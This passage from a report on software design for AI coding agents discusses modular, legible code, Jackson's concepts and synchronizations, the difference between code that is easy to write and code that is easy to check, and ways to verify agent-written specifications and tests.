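This argument depends on how much work repairs take. If agents can easily restructure a neglected program, waiting does little harm. Some early evidence suggests they can. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) had agents rewrite the part of the company's own product that kept crashing, which required rethinking the architecture. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 89 and 96 for two senior engineers, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. But this is one company's test on one program. Even if repairs are easy, a team can fix only the problems it knows about.

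The experiments so far favour the first camp on whether agents succeed more often on tidy code. The second camp has better support on efficiency, since Trivedi and Schmitt's agent processed less text in cleaner code. The second camp's main claim is about what happens over years, and agents haven't been in use long enough to test that.

### Software that shows what it does

Jackson says people can either "automate the mess", keeping current practices and leaving agents to find whatever structure there is, or design software for AI. He favours the second, and wants the software to be modular and legible, where legible means that readers can tell from the code what the program does.

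Dividing a system into many pieces isn't enough for either. Jackson cites the bank Monzo, whose software had more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them. He blames two common faults: spreading one function over several modules, and putting several functions in one module. A typical "user" module, for example, holds a person's password, phone number and profile picture, although logging in, sending notifications and displaying a profile have little to do with each other.

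Jackson proposes building programs from "concepts", self-contained services that each have one purpose. In a restaurant booking system, one concept records reservations and another tracks which tables are free. The reservation code in a conventional program would call the availability code directly, but in Jackson's version neither refers to the other. When a customer asks for a table and one is free, a separate rule, which he calls a synchronization, makes the first concept record the booking and the second mark the table as taken.

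The dependency remains, because the restaurant still mustn't book the same table twice, but Jackson has moved it into a rule that anyone can read. A reviewer who wants to know what happens when somebody books a table can start with that rule instead of following calls from file to file.

Jackson's results suggest that the difficulty also moves to the synchronizations. When he had a language model build a standard blogging application, it wrote all the concepts in one attempt but needed several for the synchronizations. He attributes this to concepts such as logging in and tagging being completely familiar, whereas the synchronizations are specific to one application. This is weak evidence for modularity, since the model may have succeeded with the concepts because its training data included thousands of login systems. A fair test would use concepts that are just as independent but new to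 the model.

### Easier to write or easier to check

A structure that helps an agent produce work may not help an outsider check it. Suppose a shop's discount rule applies on three web pages. If an agent copies the rule into each page, it can later edit any page without reading the others, but a checker has to confirm that all three copies agree. The copying lowers the measured coupling by turning a visible dependency into a hidden one. Agents seem prone to such copying, since duplication roughly doubled over the runs in SlopCodeBench.

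Conversely, a more coupled design can make work easier to check but riskier to change. If a shop's payments all have to go through one function, an auditor can read that function to find out whether the shop always checks for fraud, as long as nothing bypasses it. But the function is then a hub, and Lyu and colleagues' agents often broke programs by editing code that every input passes through.

Verraes noticed a similar difference in his own experiments. When he gave an agent only a list of requirements, its code worked, but he found it harder to understand than the code it wrote when he first gave it a model of the business. The two versions would have scored about equally on tests alone.

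Someone also has to check the restructuring. Participants at the retreat described a process in which agents first write code that works, conventional tools then flag weaknesses, and another agent fixes them one at a time. Each fix is recorded separately, so a reviewer sees small changes with a single purpose. The process depends on thorough tests to show that each fix changed the code's form and not its behavior. Patel and colleagues found that a rewritten function can pass its tests and still behave differently.

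### When the agent writes its own specification

Participants at the retreat also disagreed about whether code or specifications should be the authoritative record of what a program does. Some change only the specification, then have agents either patch the code to match or regenerate it from scratch. Verraes doubts that people can do this freely, because somebody would have to recheck the security and speed of each new version.

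Agents can also write the specification, the interfaces and the tests. A job can then look ideal for delegation, with separate parts and a passing test for each, even though nobody outside has confirmed that the tests check for the right thing. Existing structure was at least independent of the agent, whereas structure that an agent creates for its own job also needs checking.

Having somebody else write the tests catches some misreadings, but not all. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement in 5% of jobs. If it also writes the tests, it will build the same misreading into them, and all of these jobs will pass. A second agent that writes tests from the specification alone will catch most of the misreadings it doesn't share. But if half of the misreadings come from wording that would mislead any reader, about 2.5% of jobs will still pass while doing the wrong thing, and only someone who knows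 what the client wanted can catch those.

Pan and colleagues' benchmark is an example of more careful checking. They kept the tests hidden from the agents. For 108 of the 300 changes, they wrote tests from the instruction without looking at the developers' new code. Every set of tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Two language models then checked that each test matched a stated requirement, and two people from outside the project read every instruction to confirm that it asked for what the tests measured.

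A company with a new job has no developers' solution to run the tests on, but it can keep some tests from the agent, make sure they fail before the work starts, and deliberately break the finished program to see whether they fail again. The person who delegated the job, or someone who understands what that person needs, still has to approve the specification.

Pan and colleagues' reviewers could read everything because the instructions had a median length of 24 words, whereas the feature proposals in LoLBench averaged about 5,000 words. Verraes argues that specifications need clear language and boundaries so that people can verify them, whether or not the model needs them. If he is right, people may still need modular specifications after agents no longer need modular code.
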